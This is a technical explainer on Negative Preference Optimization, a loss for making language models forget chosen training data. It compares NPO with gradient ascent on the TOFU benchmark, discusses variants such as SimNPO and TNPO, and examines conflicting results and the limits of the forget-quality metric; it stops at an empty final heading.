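# Negative Preference Optimization for Unlearning in Language Models

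## What unlearning asks for and how gradient ascent fails

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is a training loss for making a language model forget chosen parts of its training data. Ruiqi Zhang, Licong Lin, Yu Bai and Song Mei proposed it in April 2024, in *Negative Preference Optimization*, as a replacement for gradient ascent. Gradient ascent was then the usual method, but it tends to wreck the model while making it forget.

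Language models memorise some of the text they train on, which can include phone numbers, copyrighted novels, or biology that would help someone build a weapon. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also give people a right to have their data deleted. A company can delete a record from a database, but it can't do the same with a model, because what the model learned from one document is spread across many weights that also affect everything else it does.

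### The retrained model as the standard

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. The examples to remove make up the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The standard for success is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

Retraining from scratch would therefore be perfect unlearning, by definition, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every deletion request. Training costs also keep rising, as Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenUnlearning*, which presents a software framework for comparing unlearning methods. Practical methods instead fine-tune the existing model, meaning that they train it a little further. Many of them keep a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, called the reference model, to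 measure how much the model has changed.

Matching the retrained model requires more than withholding information. When asked about a person in the forget set, a retrained model will usually produce a fluent guess, as language models do with unfamiliar names. A model that refuses every question about that person no longer gives the information away, but it doesn't behave like a model that never had it. Matching the retrained model's average loss on the forget set isn't enough either. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) tuned several unlearning methods on a small classifier of handwritten digits until their forget-set loss matched the retrained model's. The classifiers' outputs still differed a good deal from one another, and all of them differed substantially from the retrained model's.

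### Running training backwards

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Gradient ascent (GA) raises that loss on the forget set. Since optimisers are built to minimise, researchers usually write it as minimising the negative of the prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{forget set}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

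Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer in the training data, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to $y$ given $x$. The idea is that training on the forget set pushed the weights in one direction, so pushing them in the opposite direction should roughly undo that training and leave a model close to the retrained one.

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) reported early success with gradient ascent. The researchers used it to make GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters forget passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). They counted a passage as forgotten once the model completed it no better than it completed unseen text on average. The larger models lost little or nothing on nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks, and some scores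 rose. But forgetting many passages at once substantially reduced general performance, and the researchers had to work through the passages in smaller groups to limit the damage.

Gradient ascent also has the wrong target, because the retrained model does not do as badly as possible on the forget set. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, the retrained model should do about equally well on the forget set and the test set, since it has seen neither. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) shows that the chance of the two accuracies differing by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2\exp(-2|\mathcal{F}|\epsilon^2)$, where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of forgotten examples. For 1,000 examples and a gap of five percentage points, the bound is about 1.3%. So if the retrained model classifies 90% of new images correctly, it will almost certainly get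 close to 90% of the forgotten ones right too, and driving that figure towards zero moves the model away from the retrained one.

The same researchers tested gradient ascent on image classifiers, comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. With a forget set of only ten random images, some runs seemed to work, but finding them meant choosing the right learning rate and when to stop, and gradient ascent provides no way to know either in advance. In a logistic-regression example with correlated data, they showed that combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set can produce a model further from the retrained model than the original was.

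How much of this carries over to language models depends on what they have to forget. A model can't infer an obscure person's birthplace from other people's biographies, so a retrained model should do badly on that fact. It should still be able to write in the style of a biography, but gradient ascent lowers the probability of the whole answer, including its grammar.

The standard remedy is to add a retain loss, which is ordinary prediction loss on the retain set:

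$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{retain set}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Minimising the sum of the two losses pushes the model away from the forget set while limiting how much it changes elsewhere. Another common addition is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's predictions and the reference model's on the retain set. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

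### TOFU, the test with invented authors

Testing whether unlearning works on a language model requires a retrained model for comparison, but retraining a model that learned from much of the web is too expensive. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, got around this by using made-up facts. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictional authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs, for a total of 4,000. A looser prompt had produced authors mostly born in the 1970s whose books had "shadows" and "tides" in the title, so the researchers specified attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance.

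A model first learns about all 200 authors through fine-tuning, and must then forget two, ten or twenty of them (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Because these authors appear nowhere else, the experimenters know exactly where the model's knowledge of them came from. The retrained model also takes little compute to produce, since it needs only a fine-tuning run that leaves those authors out. TOFU is somewhat unrealistic, though, because it tests the removal of facts that a model learned in a short, late stage of training, and facts from the original web-scale training may behave differently. Dorna and colleagues list it among the three most cited and used benchmarks in the field, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto testbed.

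TOFU's scores build on a quantity called the Truth Ratio, which compares how likely the model finds wrong answers and the right one. One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The true answer is historical fiction. GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase of the true answer and five perturbed answers, which keep the form of the sentence but change the fact, for instance to romance. The ratio is

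$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ the paraphrased true answer and $\hat a_i$ the perturbed answers. The exponents correct for length, since longer answers always have lower probability. The paraphrase stands in for the original wording because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence it used. A model that knows Montenegro's genre gives the true answer a much higher probability than the false ones, so its ratio is low. For a model that never met Montenegro the answers should be on a more equal footing.

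**Forget quality** measures whether the unlearned and retrained models can be told apart by these ratios. Each model has one Truth Ratio per forget-set question, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The score is the test's p-value, which is roughly the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Higher is better, the reverse of how p-values are usually read. Maini and colleagues checked the scale with models whose training history they knew. Retrained models that had seen 90%, 95% and 99% of the data scored between 0.77 and 0.99 against one another on forget data, while a model that had learned all the authors scored about $2\times10^{-19}$ against the retrained one. Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, which is a modest bar because it means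 only that the test failed to find a difference.

**Model utility** measures performance outside the forget set. It combines the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the reference wording (ROUGE-L), and the Truth Ratio, rescaled so that higher is better. The benchmark takes each measure on three sets of questions, about the retained invented authors, real authors and general world facts. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting scores, so a single bad score can pull it down sharply. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.01, the harmonic mean is 0.08, while the ordinary average is 0.71.

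### The collapse

Zhang and colleagues observed what they named catastrophic collapse when they ran gradient ascent on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat for ten passes over the forget set. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell. On the 1% task, where they scored the model after every update, it peaked at the sixth update and then dropped steeply. On the 5% and 10% tasks, it peaked below 0.05 and then fell to nearly zero. Meanwhile, model utility quickly fell to zero, the model's predictions moved far from those of the original, and its answers turned to gibberish.

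Adding a retain loss did not keep forget quality from falling. Stopping early would help in principle, but the right time to stop varied from case to case with no apparent pattern. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues later reported a similar problem for images.

Maini and colleagues had already seen much of this when they introduced the benchmark. Their models began to produce gibberish after as few as two passes, even with methods that used the retain set. In one sample from gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the answer to a question about the future plans of Raven Marais, an invented author, began sensibly and then repeated the word "running". The two papers do not fully agree on forget quality. Maini and colleagues found some gradient-ascent checkpoints very close to the retrained model, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who averaged over five runs and used the chat version of Llama-2, found none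 above 0.05 on the larger tasks. Maini and colleagues warn that a broken model can score well on this measure by accident, because it may assign equally low probabilities to true and false answers. The benchmark therefore reports utility alongside forget quality, and both papers show heavy losses in utility.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of gradient ascent to its loss. As the probability of an answer approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the loss has no minimum at which training could settle. An answer with a probability of one in a million is forgotten for most practical purposes, but cutting that probability to one in a billion improves the loss as much as cutting it from one in a thousand to one in a million. These further cuts change weights that the model also uses to produce its other answers.

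Later work supports the diagnosis. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves, for a standard type of layered network, that gradient ascent on this kind of loss can make weights and gradients grow without limit. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) leaves plain gradient ascent out of its comparison of 14 methods because the resulting model had a utility of 0.000 and produced noise. Zhang and colleagues think that some divergence may be unavoidable when the aim is to reverse training, and they set out to slow it.

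### Direct Preference Optimization

Their replacement comes from a different line of work, which trains models to give the answers that people prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method (DPO) that learns from pairs. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"), with people deciding which is which. For any answer $y$, let $r_\theta(y)$ be the change in its log-probability since training began, measured against the frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

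$$r_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(y_w) - r_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better answer gains on the worse one, relative to where both started. Rafailov and colleagues write the formula without the factor $1/\beta$, which changes the size of the updates but not the location of the minimum.

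Each DPO update raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, scaled by a weight that depends on how well the model already separates the two. The weight starts at one half and shrinks towards zero as the gap widens, and the inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how soon. Suppose training has improved the odds of the better answer over the worse one by a factor of about 22,000, whose natural logarithm is 10. The weight is still 0.27 with $\beta=0.1$, but with $\beta=1$ it is about 0.00005, so the pair has almost no further effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

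DPO does not fit unlearning directly, because it needs a better answer to pair with each worse one, and a forget set contains only answers to avoid. One can supply "I don't know" as the better answer, but Maini and colleagues found the original DPO objective unstable on TOFU, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way tended to say they didn't know the answers to common-sense questions too. Zhang and colleagues instead derived the NPO loss by deleting the better answer from the DPO formula and keeping the rest.

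## What the mathematics and small models show

What remains of the DPO formula depends only on the answer to avoid. Zhang and colleagues double the constant in front, which gives the NPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\, r_\theta(y)\big)\Big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+\rho^{\beta}\big)\Big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

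The average is taken over the forget set. $\rho$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, so $r_\theta(y)=\log\rho$. Training starts at $\rho=1$ and pushes $\rho$ towards zero.

The NPO loss can't fall below 0, because $1+\rho^\beta$ is always greater than 1. With $\beta=0.1$ it starts at about 13.9. Training still has no stopping point, because a language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but each further cut in probability by the same factor lowers the loss by less. Cutting an answer's probability from a thousandth of its original value to a millionth lowers the loss by 3.6, and cutting it again to a billionth lowers the loss by 2.1. Under gradient ascent, each of these cuts lowers the loss by 6.9.

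Gradient ascent is the limiting case of NPO as $\beta$ goes to 0. For small $\beta$,

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+\rho^\beta\big) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \log\rho + \frac{\beta}{4}(\log\rho)^2 + \dots$$

The first term is a constant, $\log\rho$ is the gradient-ascent loss up to another constant, and the remaining terms vanish with $\beta$.

### The adaptive weight

Differentiating the loss shows how the two methods differ at each step:

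$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,W\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad W = \frac{2\rho^\beta}{1+\rho^\beta}$$

Gradient ascent has the same gradient as NPO, except that the adaptive weight $W$ is always 1. In NPO, $W$ starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the model gives the answer less probability. The constant in the loss is doubled to make $W$ start at 1. If the answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, $W$ rises above 1, up to a limit of 2.

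Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training has lowered the log-probability of every token in an answer by 0.5 nats (units of natural logarithm), so that each token is about 61% as likely as before. A 20-token answer has lost 10 nats, so $\rho^\beta=e^{-1}$ and $W$ is about 0.54. A 100-token answer has lost 50 nats, so $\rho^\beta=e^{-5}$ and $W$ is about 0.013. Although the drop per token is the same, NPO still trains on the short answer at about half strength and has nearly stopped training on the long one. The effect of a given $\beta$ therefore depends on answer length.

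### How fast the model drifts

Zhang and colleagues prove that this weight slows the model's drift in the simple case of logistic regression with two labels. They assume plain gradient descent on the forget set alone. The inputs must have lengths within fixed bounds and be linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as forget examples. They must also be nearly orthogonal, with the inner product of any two at most a constant divided by the number of examples, $n$, so that an update for one example barely affects the others.

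The theorem measures drift by the change in the model's scores on the forget examples, taking the square root of the summed squares. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, and up to constants,

$$\text{drift}_{\text{GA}} \approx \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{drift}_{\text{NPO}} \approx \sqrt{n}\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\eta t}{n}\Big)$$

Gradient ascent drifts linearly in the number of steps and NPO only logarithmically.

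The reason is easiest to see for a single example. Let $b$ be the change in the log-odds of the label to be forgotten, so $b$ starts at 0 and becomes negative. Under gradient ascent, once the label has become improbable, every step lowers $b$ by nearly the same amount, so $b'=-c$ for some constant $c$. NPO multiplies the step by $W$, which by then is roughly proportional to $e^{\beta b}$. This gives

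$$b' = -c\,e^{\beta b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b(t) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+\beta c t)$$

With $c=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, gradient ascent reaches $b=-1{,}000$ at time 1,000 and $-10{,}000$ at time 10,000, while NPO reaches about $-46$ and $-69$. NPO never stops drifting, but it soon slows enough that the choice of stopping time matters much less.

Most of these assumptions fail for language models. TOFU's questions share templates and subject matter, so their internal representations are unlikely to be nearly orthogonal, and in a deep network those representations also change during training. Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-2 with a different optimiser, AdamW, which divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient size. They point out that rescaling the whole loss does not change AdamW's steps. If $W$ shrank equally for every example, AdamW would eventually undo much of the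 slowdown.

The theorem also doesn't cover the retain set, where the collapse causes harm. *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025) tries to address this with a first-order argument. One step changes the retain loss by about $-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}$, and since NPO's gradient is much smaller than gradient ascent's, the paper concludes that performance on the retain set must fall more slowly. But the dot product also depends on the angle between the gradients, so a smaller gradient reduces the maximum damage from one step without determining the actual damage. NPO's gradient is also identical to gradient ascent's at the start of training, when $W=1$.

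Slow drift also does not amount to forgetting, since a model that never changed would have no drift at all. The theorem does not show whether NPO passes close to the retrained model as it drifts from the original model. The model affects the loss only through the probabilities it assigns to the forget-set answers, so a model that has lost a fact can have the same loss as one that has merely become unlikely to state it in the trained wording.

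### A small classifier

Retraining a small model takes seconds, so Zhang and colleagues could measure the distance to the retrained model directly. They generated 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples, each a point in 16 dimensions with a label of 0 or 1. Most forget examples were labeled 1 and most retain examples 0. The two groups lay in different regions in one version of the task and overlapped completely in the other. The classifier computed 128 fixed random features from each point, and they trained only the weights on those features. The theorem doesn't cover this setting, because there are more forget examples than trainable weights.

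The researchers ran each method for 2,000 steps and computed the KL divergence between the retrained and unlearned models' predictions, separately on the forget set and the retain set. In the version with separate regions, the original model's divergence from the retrained model was 1.70 on the forget set and 0.02 on the retain set. Every method except training on random labels for the forget set came within 0.005 of the retrained model on the forget set in the first 1,200 steps, including gradient ascent.

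Gradient ascent then kept going, and its distance on the retain set grew without levelling off, even with a retain loss. With NPO plus a retain loss, that distance rose slowly and then levelled off. NPO had the best trade-off between the two distances, and it also beat gradient ascent when neither method used the retain set. As the researchers lowered $\beta$, NPO's path approached that of gradient ascent, as expected from the algebra.

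In this experiment, gradient ascent reached the right region but couldn't stay there. This result, measured against the real target, supports the account of NPO as a brake. But the classifier contains no facts that could be hidden and later recovered, so the experiment can't distinguish removal from suppression.

### Reference model bias

A later paper, *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), argues that NPO suffers from "reference model bias" because it measures progress by distance from the original model. Three of its seven authors, Licong Lin, Ruiqi Zhang and Song Mei, also co-wrote the NPO paper.

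One complaint is that NPO's weights do not restrain the first updates. Unlearning begins from the reference model, so $\rho=1$ and $W=1$ for every example, however hard or easy it is to forget, and NPO begins as gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues measured the weights on TOFU's 5% task and found them widely spread but concentrated around 1 in the first pass over the data. Model utility also fell more during that pass than it did under their own method. The formula plainly supports this complaint, although $W$ can fall below 1 quickly. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight of a 100-token answer falls to 0.54 after the answer loses only 0.1 nats of log-probability per token.

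Another criticism of NPO is that it distributes unlearning poorly between short and long answers. When the forget set was split by length, forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half and 0.58 on the shorter half. This is weak evidence, because each half has only about 100 questions. Both scores are also far above 0.05, so the forget-quality test detected no difference from the retrained model for either half.

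Their theoretical argument for the length effect is also less general than its conclusion. Treating the log-probability as linear in a single parameter, and the reference probability as close to 1, they derive how many steps NPO needs. For an answer of $|y|$ tokens to lose $a$ nats per token, the number is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{\beta|y|a}-1}{\beta|y|^2}$$

They conclude that NPO forgets longer answers faster. This is true while $\beta|y|a$ is small, because a longer answer has more tokens contributing to its gradient. For long answers, the exponential decay of the gradient weight outweighs this. With $\beta=0.1$, within the range they searched on TOFU, a 20-token answer takes less than half as many steps as a 5-token answer to halve its per-token probability, but a 100-token answer takes about 14 times as many as a 20-token one. NPO does treat lengths unequally, but which answers it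 forgets more slowly depends on $\beta$.

The evidence on memorisation is much stronger. Fan and colleagues split the 5% forget set in half and trained the original model on the retain set and only one of the halves. They then ran NPO on both halves. Forget quality was 0.47 on the half the model had never seen and 0.00 on the half it had memorised.

Their explanation is that a memorised answer has a high reference probability, which makes $W$ small. That can't be right at the start, when $W$ is 1 for both halves, as they note in their first complaint. A better explanation is that the probabilities of memorised answers have further to fall to reach the retrained model's level. On this task, the original model gives forget-set answers an average per-token probability of about 0.99, and the retrained model about 0.15, a difference of roughly 1.9 nats per token. By the time a memorised 20-token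 answer has fallen that far, its weight at $\beta=0.1$ is only about 0.045. An unseen answer is already near the target, yet NPO pushes it away at full strength. The bias is therefore real, and it comes from measuring each answer against its own starting probability.

### SimNPO and the Markov chains

The proposed remedy, SimNPO, borrows from a variant of DPO that has no reference model. It replaces the log-ratio with the answer's average log-probability per token:

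$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

The margin $\gamma$ is normally 0. In that case the factor on the gradient-ascent update becomes

$$W' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}$$

SimNPO uses larger values of $\beta$ because it divides by length. At $\beta=2.5$, an answer with a per-token probability of 0.99 starts with a weight of about $0.99/|y|$, and one with a probability of 0.15 starts with about $0.017/|y|$. Memorised and unseen answers now have different weights at the first step. In the experiment with the divided forget set, SimNPO scored 0.70 on both halves.

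A retrained model would still give a fairly high probability to answers that are easy to guess, but SimNPO keeps lowering their probability because it applies the same absolute scale to every answer. Neither the NPO loss nor the SimNPO loss contains any information about the retrained model.

To test the two biases under controlled conditions, Fan and colleagues trained a four-layer GPT-2 on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Retain sequences moved mostly among states 1 to 3, one group of forget sequences among 4 to 6, and another among 7 to 9. The training and test data contained 10,000 retain sequences and 5,000 from each forget group. Because the researchers knew the true transition probabilities, they could compute exactly how far the model's predictions were from them.

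In one run, one forget group had sequences of 20 states and the other had sequences of 5. To match the retrained model on the short sequences, NPO had to do more damage on the retain data than SimNPO did. In another run, all sequences had 20 states, but the model had never trained on one of the forget groups. At equal damage to the retain data, NPO left a wider gap between the memorised and unseen groups than SimNPO did.

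Both results matched the researchers' predictions, with $\beta$ tuned separately for each method. But they designed the two runs to exhibit these biases and trained for only 50 iterations, so the experiment shows that the biases can occur, but not how much they matter in ordinary use. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that SimNPO, like NPO, works by driving the model away from its trained state, which inevitably reduces its general ability to some extent.

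### Gradients in a full-sized model

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, studied the mechanism in Llama-2-7B itself, on TOFU's 5% task. At each training step, they took the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on some set of data. A negative product means the step will raise the prediction loss on that data, which is the aim for the forget set but does damage on the retain set.

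For gradient ascent, both products became hugely negative. Its gradient contains the factor $1/p$ for each token, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it pushes hardest on tokens the model has already forgotten. Around step 30 this factor exceeded $10^{17}$. But before about step 20, the effect on the forget set could still outweigh the damage elsewhere. This weakens the objection that NPO begins as gradient ascent, because gradient ascent does the least harm in its early steps.

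NPO's products were far smaller. Its average weight fell quickly from 1 towards 0, and with $\beta$ at 1 or 2 training had nearly finished by step 15. Wang and colleagues compared individual examples at steps 5, 10 and 15 to test whether NPO is only a form of automatic early stopping. NPO tended to give larger weights to examples whose updates do little damage to the retain set, so it also selects among examples to some extent.

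NPO's weighting of examples is crude, and the examples it favours also tend to contribute less to forgetting. Some examples that would have produced a lot of forgetting with almost no damage received small weights, while some of the most damaging ones received middling weights, between 0.4 and 0.6 at $\beta=1$. Such errors were more common early in training. NPO still harmed the retain set across the run, so it needed a retain loss or a KL penalty alongside it. *IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a competing way of weighting examples, attributes the problem to $W$ measuring the model's confidence in its output rather than how much an example contributed to the model's parameters.

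Wang and colleagues then applied the same weighting to each token separately. Their variant, TNPO, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})\right], \qquad w_i = \frac{2\,p_\theta(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})^\beta}{p_\theta(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})^\beta + p_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})^\beta}$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it. TNPO keeps the reference model but removes the dependence on length. At $\beta=4$, a token that has lost 0.5 nats has a weight of 0.24 in an answer of any length. In the gradient measurements at $\beta=1$, TNPO had a strong effect on the forget set and almost none on the retain set.

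The token weights did not reliably pick out the facts. In an answer about the invented "Irwin Literary Prize", the first piece of "Irwin" received a small weight, while an uninformative word such as "his" could receive a large one. The researchers don't know whether this is a flaw in the weighting or a difference between how models and people process text. They recommended a simpler loss by default, which drops the reference model and weights each token by a power of its own current probability. This suggests that much of NPO's benefit comes from weakening the updates on tokens that are already improbable, with or without a reference model.

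In these measurements, Wang and colleagues count any further rise in forget-set loss as progress, even past the retrained model's level, so their goal differs from matching that model. Their dot products are also first-order estimates, which are reliable only for small steps.

None of this shows where the probability goes when NPO makes an answer less likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) studied this in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, using Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They ran NPO for 70 steps on TOFU's 5% task and recorded the finished model's answers to held-out questions. At checkpoints saved every ten steps, they then estimated whether the next NPO update would make those answers more likely.

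At every checkpoint tested, the probe showed NPO's updates pushing towards a fairly stable set of replacement answers, even though the loss doesn't specify any. The same probe gave scores near zero for a standard reinforcement-learning method, so the design of the test didn't guarantee this result. The paper summarises earlier theoretical work that offers a reason, which is that lowering the probability of one answer shifts that probability mostly to alternatives the model already favours. Those alternatives come from a model that has seen the forget set, and nothing in the loss makes them the ones a retrained model would choose.

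## What the benchmark comparisons show

Zhang and colleagues first tested NPO on a language model in 2024, in the same TOFU experiments where they saw gradient ascent collapse. They compared NPO with gradient ascent, two ways of training the model to say "I don't know", and KTO, a preference method that doesn't need paired answers. They tried most of these methods both alone and with a retain loss or a KL penalty.

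### The original result

On the 1% task, three versions of NPO reached nearly perfect forget quality, and some of the older methods also scored above 0.05. On the 5% task, only NPO methods scored above 0.05. On the 10% task, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility. The resulting model answered questions about forgotten authors in fluent sentences that had the usual format but the wrong facts, much as a retrained model does.

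The comparison scores each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. Nobody could find that epoch without a retrained model, so the scores are optimistic. But this choice can't explain NPO's lead, because it most helps unstable methods like gradient ascent, which is scored just before it collapses. NPO's forget quality levelled off after several epochs, so its score depends less on when training stops.

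When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 on the 10% task, both utility and forget quality improved. Between 2 and 5, utility kept rising but forget quality fell, possibly because the NPO term had become too weak by comparison. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the format and grammar of the answers while NPO removes the specific facts.

The experiments also tested larger forget sets than TOFU's standard tasks. NPO with a retain loss was the only method to exceed a forget quality of 0.05 when forgetting 20% or 30% of the data. At 50% it scored only about 0.001, but raising the retain weight to 5 brought it above 0.05. A weight of 12 did the same at 90%. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases.

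These last results are weaker evidence than they look. To avoid writing new false answers for the Truth Ratio, the researchers scored every task above 10% on questions from the standard 10% forget set. On the 90% task, that set has 400 of the 3,600 forgotten question-answer pairs. The retain set is the 400 pairs that TOFU reserves for measuring utility, so the retain loss trains the model on some of the questions that determine its utility score. Retraining would also take less computation than unlearning here, with about 60 updates at the paper's batch size and number of passes, compared with more than 1,100 for NPO.

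### Conflicting scores on the same task

Later papers repeated the standard TOFU tasks and got very different scores for NPO. Fan and colleagues, who proposed SimNPO, measured a forget quality of 0.79 for NPO and 0.99 for SimNPO on the 5% task, averaged over five trials. Gradient ascent, with or without a retain loss, scored below 0.00000001, which agrees with the original result. Wang and colleagues reported a log p-value of −9.96 for NPO on the same task, which is a p-value of about 0.00005 if the logarithm is natural, as it appears to be. The newest comparison, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026), applied six unlearning methods to the same fine-tuned model and tested the resulting models with ordinary, non-adversarial questions. NPO scored above 0.9 on all three tasks.

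| Test | Model | 1% task | 5% task | 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | near 1 | above 0.05 | above 0.05 |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | not reported | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 0.27 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The low scores probably come from the training settings. Fan and colleagues trained NPO for up to 20 passes, tried values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2, added a retain loss and kept the best-performing model. Wang and colleagues trained for five passes with $\beta=0.5$ and a KL penalty. Their batches were half the size that Zhang and colleagues used, so the number of updates was about the same as in the original experiments.

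The larger $\beta$ is the most likely cause. By the time the probability of a memorised 20-token answer falls to the retrained model's level, NPO's adaptive weight is about 0.045 with $\beta=0.1$, but only about $10^{-8}$ with $\beta=0.5$. The push to forget would therefore fade long before the probability reached that level, while the KL penalty kept pulling the model back towards the original.

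That can't be the whole explanation, because this NPO model was also badly damaged. Wang and colleagues measured extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete an answer after seeing only a little of it. On the retained authors, the model's score fell from 0.83 to 0.17. Their tuning procedure also compares methods by extraction strength, not by closeness to the retrained model. No experiment in either paper changes these settings one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown.

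Model utility greatly understates the damage NPO does, even in the favourable results. In the 5% test by Fan and colleagues, NPO's utility was 0.57, against 0.62 for the retrained model. On questions about real authors and world facts, its answers overlapped with the reference wording about as much as the retrained model's did. On the invented authors the model was supposed to remember, however, the overlap (ROUGE-L) was 0.47, compared with 0.97 after retraining. SimNPO did only slightly better, at 0.54. NPO therefore did most of its damage close to the forget set. Utility fell only slightly because it averages over all three groups of questions, and some of the scores for real authors and world facts rose.

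### What a high p-value means

A forget quality of 0.92 means that the test detected no difference between the unlearned and retrained models, but this may be only because there were too few questions. It does not mean there is a 92% chance that the models are the same.

The 1% task has 40 questions, so each model contributes 40 ratios. At that sample size, a p-value of 0.92 means that the two cumulative distributions differ by at most five questions in 40, or 12.5 percentage points. Even a gap of 30 points keeps the p-value above the 0.05 threshold. On the 5% task, which has 200 questions, the largest gap that does so is 13.5 points.

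The same gap therefore gives a lower, and so worse, p-value on a larger forget set. A gap of 6.5 points gives a p-value of 0.79 with 200 questions and 0.37 with 400. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, NPO's p-value dropped from 0.79 on the 5% task to 0.29 on the 10% task, which may be due more to the larger sample than to worse forgetting. For the same reason, a ranking of methods by p-value on the 1% task can depend on two or three questions.

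The test also compares the two sets of ratios without matching them question by question, so two models could have identical distributions while giving high probability to different facts. And because the Truth Ratio uses answers written in advance, it doesn't measure the text a model generates. Fan and colleagues found that NPO's answers sometimes repeated themselves or contained stray German words such as "Hinweis". The retrained model's answers had neither fault, yet NPO's forget quality on this task was 0.79.

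Forget quality can also disagree sharply with other measures. TNPO, the token-by-token variant from Wang and colleagues, cut extraction strength on the 5% forget set from 0.77 to 0.02 and left utility intact, but its forget quality was exactly as bad as before unlearning. This pattern could arise if the model had stopped reciting the answers but still ranked them above false ones. It could also arise if the model had overshot the retrained one, since the p-value doesn't show the direction of the gap. The researchers did not resolve the disagreement and called for more work on how reliable these measures are.

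### News articles and hazardous knowledge

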